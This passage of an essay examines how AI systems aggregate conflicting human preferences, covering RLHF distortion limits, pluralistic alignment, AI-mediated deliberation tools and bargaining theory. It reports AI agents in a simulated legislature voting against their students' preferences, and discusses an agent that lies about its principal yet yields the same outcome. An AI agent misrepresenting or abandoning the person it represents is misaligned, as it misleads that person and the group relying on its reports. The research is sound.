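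They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the logit rule with her own utilities and a shared β. They also assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons and considers one prompt at a time. To interpret β, they suppose that someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time, which gives β ≈ 4.6.

Ana's Fridays show where the loss comes from. Suppose that 18% of annotators are like her, valuing quiet at 1 and music at 0, while the other 82% value music at 0.1 and quiet at 0. Ana's group picks quiet 99% of the time, but the others care so little that they pick music only 61% of the time. Quiet therefore wins just under half the comparisons, and a reward fitted to these comparisons favours music. But quiet has an average utility of 0.18 and music only 0.082, so a model that chooses music loses more than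 half of the average utility it could have achieved.

If everyone had chosen reliably, quiet would have won only 18% of comparisons. Inconsistent choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, because the choices of people who don't much care partly cancel out. But choices carry little information about differences between strong preferences. Ana already picks quiet 99% of the time, so caring twice as much could raise that by at most one percentage point.

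Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit on every method. They balance the two groups so that every comparison comes out at exactly 50–50, and add many other options that the majority likes equally well. The data then contain no clue about which option the minority values so highly. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

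which is about 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | Free to change the model completely | Has to stay close to the starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

(The figures are for β = 4.6. For RLHF without the constraint, the distortion is at least about β when β is large.)

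Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee by not using a reward. It looks for a model whose responses no rival model could beat more than half the time, and that model may mix several responses. For the neighbours, whose Saturday preferences among supper, film and records form a cycle, it would suggest each a third of the time. RLHF can't represent that cycle because it gives each option a single score, which puts the options in order.

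Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it can still pick the wrong answer to a particular question. In the example about the neighbour's music, it picks A if annotators choose reliably, because A wins both its majority votes. A is the right choice under the second set of scores but the wrong one under the first.

Gölz and colleagues' worst result for RLHF also relies on an unusual set-up, in which nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards are therefore least accurate for the two responses the model actually has to choose between. They leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the model itself. Their results show how badly RLHF can do but don't measure how any deployed model has done. Averaging utility also assumes that Ana's 1 and Ben's 0.1 are on the same scale, which Arrow denied.

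More informative data would reduce this limitation. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to work out what types of people a population contains, under certain assumptions about their preferences. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is. Both are easy to record, but the standard method discards them.

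### What the repairs keep of each person

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the single reward, which preserve different amounts of the individual:

| What the model learns | What survives of Ana's preference |
| --- | --- |
| A distribution of scores for each response | Some people feel very differently about Friday music |
| A reward for each type of person | Her type's view, if the method finds her type |
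| The same, then the best result for the worst-off type | Some protection for her type |
| A reward for each user | Her own view, as far as a few comparisons reveal it |

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the first of these, distributional preference learning. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which criterion applied. For 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher. The distributional version detected that opinions on such responses varied widely. When the researchers scored each response by the low end of its distribution, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

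That kind of caution is useful for harmful responses, which a developer wants the model to avoid even if many annotators liked them. It helps Ana less, because a wide spread of scores for Friday music would show her agent that some people strongly object, but not whether she does.

MixDPO, a method from Imai and colleagues, instead lets the strength of preference vary from one comparison to another, so that frequent but weak preferences don't outweigh rare but strong ones. On a dataset built to capture differences in values, it improved the average result across demographic groups without lowering the overall average. They tested it on two small models, the larger with 2.8 billion parameters. MixDPO also learns how strengths vary in general without linking them to particular people.

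Modeling annotators as a mixture of types comes closer to representing individual preferences. A typical method groups annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices and fits a reward to each group. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a group that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real community or stable value. The grouping also affects the outcome. If every type has equal weight, splitting one type in two doubles its influence relative to each of the others, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

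Max-min methods apply the least misery rule to types of people, and the type they protect may be the majority. In the Friday example, music gives Ana's group 0 and quiet gives the others 0. If the model can alternate, the max-min solution is quiet on one Friday in eleven, which gives both groups an average of 0.09. Ana's group does badly because the others get so little from either option that they need ten Fridays of music to match what Ana's group gets from one quiet Friday.

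Few users provide enough comparisons to train their own reward from scratch, though that would seem to solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues explain that these methods therefore describe each user as a blend of a few components learned from everybody, and use a handful of the user's choices to work out the blend. This should work well for a taste that many people share to different degrees, such as a liking for short answers. But the components may not capture a religious observance that matters on one evening a week. The method would then approximate Ana's preferences as closely as it could from the ways other people differ, much as the survey twins did.

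### Three meanings of pluralism

These repairs concern what the model learns, but a developer also has to decide what the model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

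- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions in its answer. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society regards as reasonable.)
- A steerable model adopts a perspective on request, for instance by giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- A distributional model, asked many times, gives the three answers in proportions of 50, 30 and 20.

Each aim can fail in a way that a simple test would miss. An Overton model can appear broad by including views that hardly anyone holds, and the *Roadmap* warns of false balance if the window is badly drawn. A steerable model told that its user is religious may change its answers a lot, but towards a stereotype. A distributional model can match the overall total while being wrong about every group. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose an option, and a model that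 swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall.

RLHF makes it especially hard for a model to match the spread of opinion among people. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), models before RLHF partly match the spread of opinion in their training text. RLHF destroys that match when it turns a 60–40 split into 98–2.

Research on the three aims is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both an aim and the real population they measured it against. Some studies covered more than one combination of aim and population. In total, 18 combinations were for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only 4 for Overton pluralism. None of the 4 Overton combinations checked whether the answer covered the views within a particular country or subgroup. Developers can train for the Overton aim directly, as *Overton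 Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model, but there is little evidence yet about whose views such models leave out.

An agent that represents one person mainly needs to be steerable. An Overton agent would instead explain to Ben and Chloe that opinions differ on Friday music, and a distributional agent would defend Ana's evening only 18% of the time.

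### Where personalisation sends the conflict

Giving different types of people different responses can serve them better than any single shared policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its preferred response and 0 from the other, which the other type prefers. Any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its preferred response achieves 1. Their method extends the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups, again with one comparison per person. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

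Coffee suits this approach because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The same is true of much of what people ask a chatbot for, including information about student grants. But in the courtyard, all three neighbours hear the same music or the same quiet. If each agent represents its principal perfectly, Ana's will ask for quiet and the other two will ask for music. A shared reward would have imposed a compromise during training, but personalised agents have to find one themselves. Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that a single system containing several learned perspectives still needs a rule for combining them.

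Moving the conflict to their agents lets Ana, Ben and Chloe see the disagreement and object to the result, whereas nobody consulted them about the reward. But the agents may still share a base model, and so judge the same settlements reasonable. If those judgments came from a reward that favours options few people rank last, all three agents might quickly agree on music until eight, an hour into Ana's observance.

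## Agents that deliberate and vote for their principals

Personalised agents that disagree could reach a decision by discussing the question, voting on it, or bargaining. Systems in which agents discuss and vote borrow much of their design from earlier systems in which people speak for themselves with help from AI.

### When people speak for themselves

Polis is an online platform for mapping what a large group thinks. People write short statements, such as "there should be no music on Fridays", and vote on one another's. A program then groups people who voted alike and picks out the statements that unite or divide the groups. If everyone in Ana's building took part, Polis might show that a large group wants music most evenings, a small group wants quiet Fridays, and both agree that music should end by ten. Ana could vote for quiet Fridays without explaining herself, but her vote wouldn't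 show how much she cares. Such platforms can also do little with the content of what people write, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does work with the content. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system hears from each person privately and then proposes a statement that all of them might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used this procedure with groups of about five:

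1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that people will see.
4. People rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
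5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and people rank those too.

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system's statements with those of a trained group member who acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (about 126 words versus 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The comparison covers only first drafts, because the human mediators had no chance to revise theirs.

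In three further sets of groups, people preferred the system's revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might simply have valued a statement more after working on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote criticisms, and the system wrote some new statements with access to them and others without. Groups ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised ones gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. People's positions moved closer together, which didn't happen when they exchanged opinions without a mediator. But support for the majority's position grew. A group can become less divided because its minority gives way, so this convergence doesn't show that a view like Ana's would survive.

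In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the system's success to the simulated election in step 3. This step could also overlook Ana's preference without her noticing. If the model reads "I'd rather Fridays were quiet" as a mild wish, it may predict that she would rank a vague draft above one that protects Fridays, and she might never see the one that protects them. The researchers warn that such errors may be more common for people from underrepresented groups and for those who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. These corrections may be more necessary with a general-purpose language model, since a small, older model trained on people's rankings predicted rankings better than a large one without that training.

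They also warn that a statement meant to satisfy thousands of people could be short and bland. To avoid this, they propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could check the statements at every stage. But if 18% of the residents want quiet Fridays, most tables will have only one or two of them, and their view could disappear at the first stage. The method still needs testing, as does the assumption that people will state their opinions sincerely when those opinions affect a real decision.

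### Choosing several statements

A group can avoid some of the pressure towards blandness if it doesn't need a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn people's written opinions into a slate of statements that represents the group's views proportionally.

If k statements are chosen to represent n people, each should represent n/k of them, so five statements for 100 people should represent 20 people each. A standard called justified representation requires that whenever at least 20 people would all approve some statement, at least one of them approves one of the five chosen. The standard also covers statements that nobody has written yet, so the system needs a language model to find them.

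Satisfying one person out of 20 is a low bar. Fish and colleagues therefore propose balanced justified representation, which assigns every person to a statement, with 20 people for each. Suppose people score statements, and take any score θ. There must be no group of 20 people who would all score some other statement at θ or higher but who all score their assigned statements below θ. Their procedure works like this:

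1. A language model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest score among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. The system assigns that statement to the 20 people who score it highest and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps until everyone has a statement.

If the language model works perfectly, no group can have the complaint described above. Suppose 20 people would all score some statement at θ or higher. All 20 remain until the system sets the first of them aside, so the model could choose that statement until then. Any statement it chooses instead must have a 20th-highest score of at least θ. The first group member set aside is among the 20 people who score the chosen statement highest, so that person also scores it at θ or higher.

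Real models make mistakes. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for a model whose predicted scores are off by at most β and whose statements fall short of the best possible by at most δ. A group may then have a complaint, but not one in which every member would gain more than 2β + δ. (Other errors can raise the size a group needs before the guarantee covers it.)

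Fish and colleagues tested their method by condensing the opinions of 100 people into five statements. If 18 of those people had wanted quiet Fridays, they would have been too few for the guarantee, but a sixth statement would have lowered the threshold from 20 to 17. A slate of three could give Ana, Ben and Chloe a statement each, which would preserve all their differences, but they would still have to decide about Friday.

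### When an agent can take someone's place

In all these systems, people have to write and vote themselves. An agent could do both for Ana, but we would need a way to judge how well it represents her. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the group reaches the outcome it would have reached had she taken part. The agent doesn't need to use her exact words, since differences in style may not affect the decision. But a small difference that does matter can grow over several rounds of discussion, so comparing single messages isn't enough.

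In mathematical form, they compare how good the outcomes are for the participants:

discrepancy = max L(E[Q(ω)] with the people, E[Q(ω)] with their agents),

where ω is the outcome, Q gives each participant's payoff from it, E is an average over what might happen, and L measures the difference between the two sets of payoffs. The maximum covers every decision procedure and payoff function under consideration, and a perfect representative has a discrepancy of zero.

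An agent can meet this standard while misdescribing its principal. Suppose Ana wants quiet, but her agent tells the neighbours that she loves loud music. Music then wins a majority vote against quiet by three to none instead of two to one, so the outcome is the same. Taking the maximum over several procedures helps, because the false claim would change the result if the neighbours added up scores. But if the agent won quiet Fridays by inventing a migraine, the outcome could still be the same as if Ana had taken part herself. She might object to the lie, but the standard measures only outcomes.

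Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine. They trained models to write the participants' criticisms in step 4. When these models replaced one person or the whole group, the participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. It fell significantly when the replacements were models without this training.

A second test shows how a decision procedure can hide a bad representative. Models wrote criticisms to replace people's real ones, and a language model compared the resulting final statements with those based on the real criticisms. Replacing one person's criticism made only a small difference, even when the weakest model wrote the replacement, but replacing everyone's made a larger one. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. If so, an agent for someone with an unusual view,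 such as Ana, could do its job badly and still appear to represent her well. Language models made all these judgments, and the researchers intended their agents for simulations, not to replace people in real decisions.

### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents do represent people in deliberations. Each agent takes part as follows:

1. It interviews its user and saves what it learns in a memory, a text document that it carries from one deliberation to the next.
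2. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it thinks it knows enough about. It writes a short opinion from its memory. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and then it interviews her about the topic first.
3. It reads everyone's opinions and may propose a candidate statement for the whole group.
4. It ranks all the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner.
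5. The user can correct the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the website then works out the winner again.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine can also use, is a way to deal with majority cycles like the one among the neighbours' Saturday plans. Suppose nine households vote on those plans:

| Comparison | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| Supper over film | 7–2 |
| Film over records | 6–3 |
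| Records over supper | 5–4 |

Every plan loses to another, so the method also compares them through chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. Supper beats film with 7 votes and film beats records with 6, so the chain from supper to records has a strength of 6. Records beat supper directly, but with only 5 votes, so supper ranks above records. Supper's direct victory over film has a strength of 7, while the chain from film through records to supper has a strength of 5, so supper also ranks above film and wins overall. With three neighbours and a 2–1 result in every comparison, all the chains would be equally strong and the plans would tie.

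Under this method, near-copies of a statement don't split the vote, which is useful when language models write the candidate statements. When an agent proposes a new statement, the website puts it in the middle of each other agent's ranking until that other agent reviews it.

By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where a higher number means more similar:

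| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| Submitted by an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer user profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions. The correlation between the length of a user's profile and the similarity of her agent's opinions to other agents' opinions was slightly positive, at 0.15. The agents may have been defaulting to their models' usual answers, as the digital twins did when they had too little information about a person.

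The topic interviews seem to have brought out more distinctive opinions, but there were only 33, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong either, since agents should agree when their users do. The researchers would have had to ask the users which opinions were more accurate.

#### Whose statement is it?

Low and colleagues then compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. For representativeness, a language model read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether a method's statement or a baseline statement fitted better. The baseline came from a single model that had read all the opinions. The judge also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something close to a finished law. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku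 4.5 each judged every method. These are the results for Habermolt, the baseline, and a single model told to be specific:

| | Habermolt | Told to be specific | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Preferred to the baseline** | | | |
| GPT as judge | 62% | 26% | 50% |
| Claude as judge | 93% | 87% | 50% |
| **Actionability** | | | |
| GPT as judge | 2.2 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude as judge | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

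Habermolt's statements were the most representative but much less actionable than the specific ones. This makes sense, because naming an institution or a deadline gives people something to disagree with. The size of the trade-off depends on which model judges the statements. GPT rated the specific statements low on representativeness, while Claude rated them almost as high as Habermolt's.

The agents used their profiles of the principals to rank the candidate statements, and the judges used the same profiles to decide whether a statement represented a principal. The principals did not judge this themselves. If Ana's profile left out Fridays, her agent would rank a statement about regular evening music highly, and the judge would agree that it represented her.

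#### Why few users correct their agents

The users could have caught such mistakes, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent on Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys suggest that people won't check what their agents say if the outcome changes nothing in their lives. The website sends users a weekly email highlighting an opinion they may disagree with, but it has been hard to get people to come back.

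Users made few corrections. Several asked their agents to tone down a claim, for instance by changing "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally", and others asked them to add a consideration they had left out. One user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up. Habermolt instructs agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging, which may encourage overstatement.

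Correcting an agent also doesn't change the opinions it has already submitted. If Ana told her agent about Fridays, it could use this only in later deliberations. The more deliberations an agent has joined, the more opinions its user has to find and fix.

### How much to tell the agent

If an agent falls back on its model's usual answers when it knows too little, its principal has a reason to tell it more. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse how much two people would choose to reveal when an AI represents each of them. They describe a person's preference as a number θ and the model's initial guess about people in general as μ. The agent's expected report is

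λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each person wants a decision close to her own θ, but revealing more takes effort.

Suppose Ana wants a volume of 0 on Fridays, Ben wants 8, and the model assumes that people want 6. If neither reveals anything, the decision is 6. If Ana reveals enough to make λ = 0.5, her agent reports 3 and the decision falls to 4.5. Ben can raise it to 5 by doing the same, which gives Ana a reason to reveal still more. If Ben had wanted 2, Ana's disclosure would have moved the decision his way without him revealing anything. Chen and colleagues find more generally that people on opposite sides of the model's guess compete to reveal more, while people on the same side tend to rely on each other's disclosures.

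This simplified model describes each person with one number and assumes that nobody needs to keep secrets. Disclosure could take away some of Ana's privacy as well as her time. She would therefore be under the most pressure to reveal the observance during a conflict with her neighbours, which is when she might least want them to know about it.

### A legislature of agents

Habermolt's agents propose and rank statements but don't make deals. *Training AI to Govern for Us* also describes a simulated legislature in which the Stanford class let the students' voting agents trade votes. These agents, which had matched their students on 62% of votes, each received 100 tokens and voted on the three most divisive shareholder proposals. They could make public statements and offer tokens in return for votes. Once an agent accepted an offer, the program forced it to vote as agreed. The students could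 watch but not intervene.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens it received on the other two. The student thought this matched his preferences better than any other part of the exercise, though *Training AI to Govern for Us* notes that it may have been a fluke.

Other agents abandoned their principals' concerns. One voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another gave way on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she hadn't given it enough personality to hold out under pressure.

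Many agents also paid others for votes those agents were already going to cast. Suppose 14 agents support a proposal and 16 oppose it. Paying one of the 14 for their support doesn't change the result, but paying two of the 16 to switch reverses it. Because the deals were binding, paying a supporter could still make sense if it locked in the vote before an opponent bought it. But the students saw no sign of a coherent plan like this. The agents may not have understood whose vote mattered, or they may have had little reason to spend carefully because the tokens were worth nothing outside the game.

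A single run with a small model can't show how common these failures are. Agents with more time can also develop other problems. In an earlier experiment by the class's instructor, agents that shared out tokens wrote themselves a constitution. It grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000 over twelve sessions, and the agents eventually spent nearly all their debates on procedure instead of policy.

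### Voting rules that tolerate mistaken agents

If agents often misjudge their principals, a group could choose a voting rule that limits the effect of their mistakes. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024; journal version 2026) tested this in simulations of 363 elections with more than 50,000 AI voters. They used data from US national elections and from Aarau in Switzerland, where residents voted on how to spend a public budget. Six language models read descriptions of real voters, including their political interests and, in Aarau, the kinds of projects they favoured, and then voted in their place.

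The researchers compared options in pairs to score how closely the AI ballots matched the real ones. The average score was 84.5% for the US elections. In Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, it was 28% for a survey held before the vote and under 6% for the vote itself. Aarau's overall results matched much better than the individual ballots, especially under rules that represent voters proportionally. Under two such rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the results had an average consistency of 69.9%, which the researchers report as 31.6% higher than under the usual rule of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out.

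Equal shares divides the budget equally between the voters. Each voter's share can pay only for projects she supports, and a project goes ahead if its supporters' shares can cover the cost. Suppose 100 residents of Ana's building have €10,000, or €100 each, and 20 of them want a bench that costs €500. They can pay for it with €25 each. If the residents' agents miss ten of these supporters, the other ten can still pay for it with €50 each. Under the usual rule, losing ten votes could put the bench behind more popular projects and leave it without funding.

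This also explains part of the result in Aarau. Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, which need little support and so can still win when many ballots are mistaken. Having more winners can also raise the consistency score, but when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, equal shares was still 22.8% more consistent than the usual rule.

This stability can hide how badly an agent represents its principal, as the majority vote in the courtyard did. When 80% of Aarau's voters were absent from a simulation, equal shares still funded 84% of the same projects. If the result hardly changes when most voters stay away, it won't change much when their agents vote wrongly either.

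The models also voted less consistently than people when the ballot format changed, for example from approving projects to dividing points among them. People's choices agreed across formats 97% of the time, compared with 71–76% for most of the models. An agent might therefore support a project on one kind of ballot and not on another, even if its principal would support it on both. The study used older and mostly small models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

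Majumdar and colleagues think AI voters are most useful for representing people who want to take part but face obstacles, such as poor digital skills. In their simulations, some projects lost because likely non-voters were absent, and having agents vote for those people restored some of the wins. They don't recommend using agents to replace people who choose not to vote.

### What an agent needs to know besides positions

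A proportional rule could help Ana if the neighbours divided the evenings of the week among themselves. With seven evenings and three people, she would be entitled to at least two. But an agent that knew only that she prefers quiet might secure Mondays and Tuesdays, even if other evenings mattered more to her.

Her agent needs to know her priorities. Friday evening comes first, so if the agent had 100 tokens to spend on the week, it should be ready to spend them all on that one evening. It should also keep her qualifications, since Habermolt's users had to correct agents that turned a qualified view into an absolute one. If she says "I'd like Sundays quiet if nobody minds", the agent shouldn't present that as a demand in the negotiation.

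Ana's agent also needs to know which trades she would accept, and a list of her positions on each evening doesn't include that. She might accept music on the other six evenings in return for quiet Fridays, but refuse to sell a Friday for any number of tokens.

Finally, it needs limits that no offer can override. Another agent can outbid even a very high priority if it offers enough. Ana's limits might be that no music plays during her observance and that her agent never reveals the reason. Telling a language model about these limits may not be enough, given how the students' agents behaved under pressure. The class's program enforced every deal an agent accepted. A similar program could check each deal against Ana's limits before accepting it, and send any that broke them back to her.

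## Agents that bargain for their principals

Ben and Chloe can outvote Ana, but if they need her agreement, they have to offer her something she values more than what she gives up. Economists have long argued that neighbours could settle many disputes this way if bargaining weren't so slow and expensive. AI agents might make it faster and cheaper.

### Coase's cattle

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the harm in such a dispute is reciprocal, although people usually describe it as one person harming another and ask how to stop him. Ben's music harms Ana, but banning the music would harm Ben, so somebody has to decide which harm to allow.

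Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's field. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3 after his other costs. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it. Keeping the steer still costs him $3, because he gives up the farmer's money. The size of the herd is the same either way, and the law only determines who pays whom.

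This result, which economists call the Coase theorem, assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase himself considered very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, propose terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When this costs more than a deal would gain, people don't make the deal, and whatever the law initially allowed continues.

### A price for every nuisance

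In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argued that personal AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his description, an agent would know that its user tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. If her child has asthma, it could charge delivery trucks a fee for using her street, and each truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the agents would drop the fee or even pay the neighbour.

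People would not bother to negotiate such small deals. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents can start bargaining much earlier than people do, hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for longer, because agents cost so little to run. They also warn that offers can cause congestion when they are so easy to make, and that it is unclear who would receive the gains.

Krier's agents have two ways of reaching a decision. In the economic mode, the outcome depends on what people are willing to pay, which he thinks suits commercial matters such as delivery routes. In the democratic mode, everyone has an equal vote regardless of wealth, which he recommends for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But somebody has to decide which mode applies, and that can be difficult. In one of Krier's own examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building among people's homes,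 and the agents settle it by price, although the building would change the character of the neighbourhood.

He also places three limits on an agent, one inside another. The outermost is the law, so an agent can't help with fraud even if its user wants it to. Within the law, the company that provides the agent sets its own terms, and users who dislike them can switch to a competitor. Within those terms, the user can adapt the agent to her values. Ana's instruction never to trade her Fridays would be one such adaptation. It would bind her agent, but it wouldn't oblige Ben and Chloe to keep quiet.

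### A club of three neighbours

When a project needs everyone's consent, any person can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to address this. Each neighbour privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns these numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal closes, everyone receives the same clearing price. He argues that neighbours then do best by reporting honestly, because exaggerating can make the deal fail and won't raise anyone's payment.

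Whether that is true depends on how the software sets the common price. A natural reading is that it pays everyone the highest of the minimums, which is the smallest equal payment they would all accept. Suppose an organiser wants the courtyard for a Saturday event that is worth €200 to her. Ben would accept €10, Chloe €20 and Ana €60.

| Ana's report | Payment to each neighbour | Total | Does the deal close? | Ana's gain |
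| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €60 (honest) | €60 | €180 | Yes | €0 |
| €66 | €66 | €198 | Yes | €6 |
| €70 | €70 | €210 | No | €0 |

If Ana adds €6 to her number, she and each of the others get €6 more, and the organiser still comes out €2 ahead. Ben could do the same by reporting €66. Exaggerating is useless only for someone whose number stays below the highest. In a large market, a buyer can replace a seller who asks too much, but the organiser needs all three neighbours.

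Ana wouldn't normally know that the organiser's limit was €200. Suppose she thinks that any limit from €0 to €300 is equally likely. An honest report gains her nothing even if the deal closes, while reporting €80 gives her a 20% chance of gaining €20, her highest possible average gain. The total would be €240 and this organiser would refuse the deal, although the neighbours' true minimums add up to only €90. The four of them would miss a combined gain of €110.

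The rule can also prevent good deals when everybody is honest. An organiser with €150 could cover the three minimums, but not the three payments of €60 that the rule requires. Paying each person only her own minimum would solve that problem, but it would give all three a reason to exaggerate their minimums.

### Good deals that no rule can guarantee

A better rule for the club would not remove the conflict entirely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that it arises even with one seller and one buyer. Each has a reservation price, which is the least the seller would accept or the most the buyer would pay, and neither knows the other's. An ideal rule would meet four conditions:

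1. Each of them does best by reporting honestly if the other does.
2. Neither expects to lose by taking part.
3. They trade whenever the buyer's reservation price is higher than the seller's.
4. Nobody else has to contribute money.

No rule meets all four if the ranges of possible prices overlap and any price within each range could occur. (The proof also assumes that the two prices are independent and that neither person minds risk.)

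Suppose the seller would accept as little as €40 and the buyer would pay as much as €60. A rule can remove the buyer's reason to understate his price by charging him the lowest price he could have reported and still got the object, €40. It can remove the seller's reason to overstate hers by paying her the highest price she could have reported and still sold, €60. Someone then has to supply the missing €20. Other payment rules can shift this shortfall from one case to another, but they can't eliminate it on average.

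Without outside money, some trades that would benefit both sides have to fail. Suppose the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay are each equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100. Under the best possible rule, they trade only when the buyer's price is at least €25 above the seller's. An ordinary way of haggling achieves this, in which both name a figure and split the difference if the buyer's is higher. A seller who would accept €40 then asks for about €52, and a buyer who would pay €60 offers about €48, so they don't trade, although each could have gained €10. On average, this haggling misses 44% of the trades that would benefit both sides, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two lose only 16% of the possible gains.

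They could instead fix the price in advance and each say yes or no. Since their answers can't change the price, neither has a reason to lie. A fixed price of €50 would lose 25% of the gains in this example. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the loss is at most half when the seller's median price is below the buyer's. The club could do the same by offering €65 each and going ahead only if all three accept. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, but somebody would have to choose the €65 without knowing what the neighbours or the organiser would accept.

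Faster bargaining doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible set of rules and any amount of haggling. Its other assumptions matter more. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they would pay. Agents might also make prices less private. If the organiser's agent could work out Ana's minimum from her past behaviour, the two sides would reach a deal more easily, but Ana might receive only €60.

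The problem gets worse with more people. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. Mailath and Postlewaite found that when people's values are private and independent, the probability of agreeing to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows, under very mild conditions. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the change is worthwhile.

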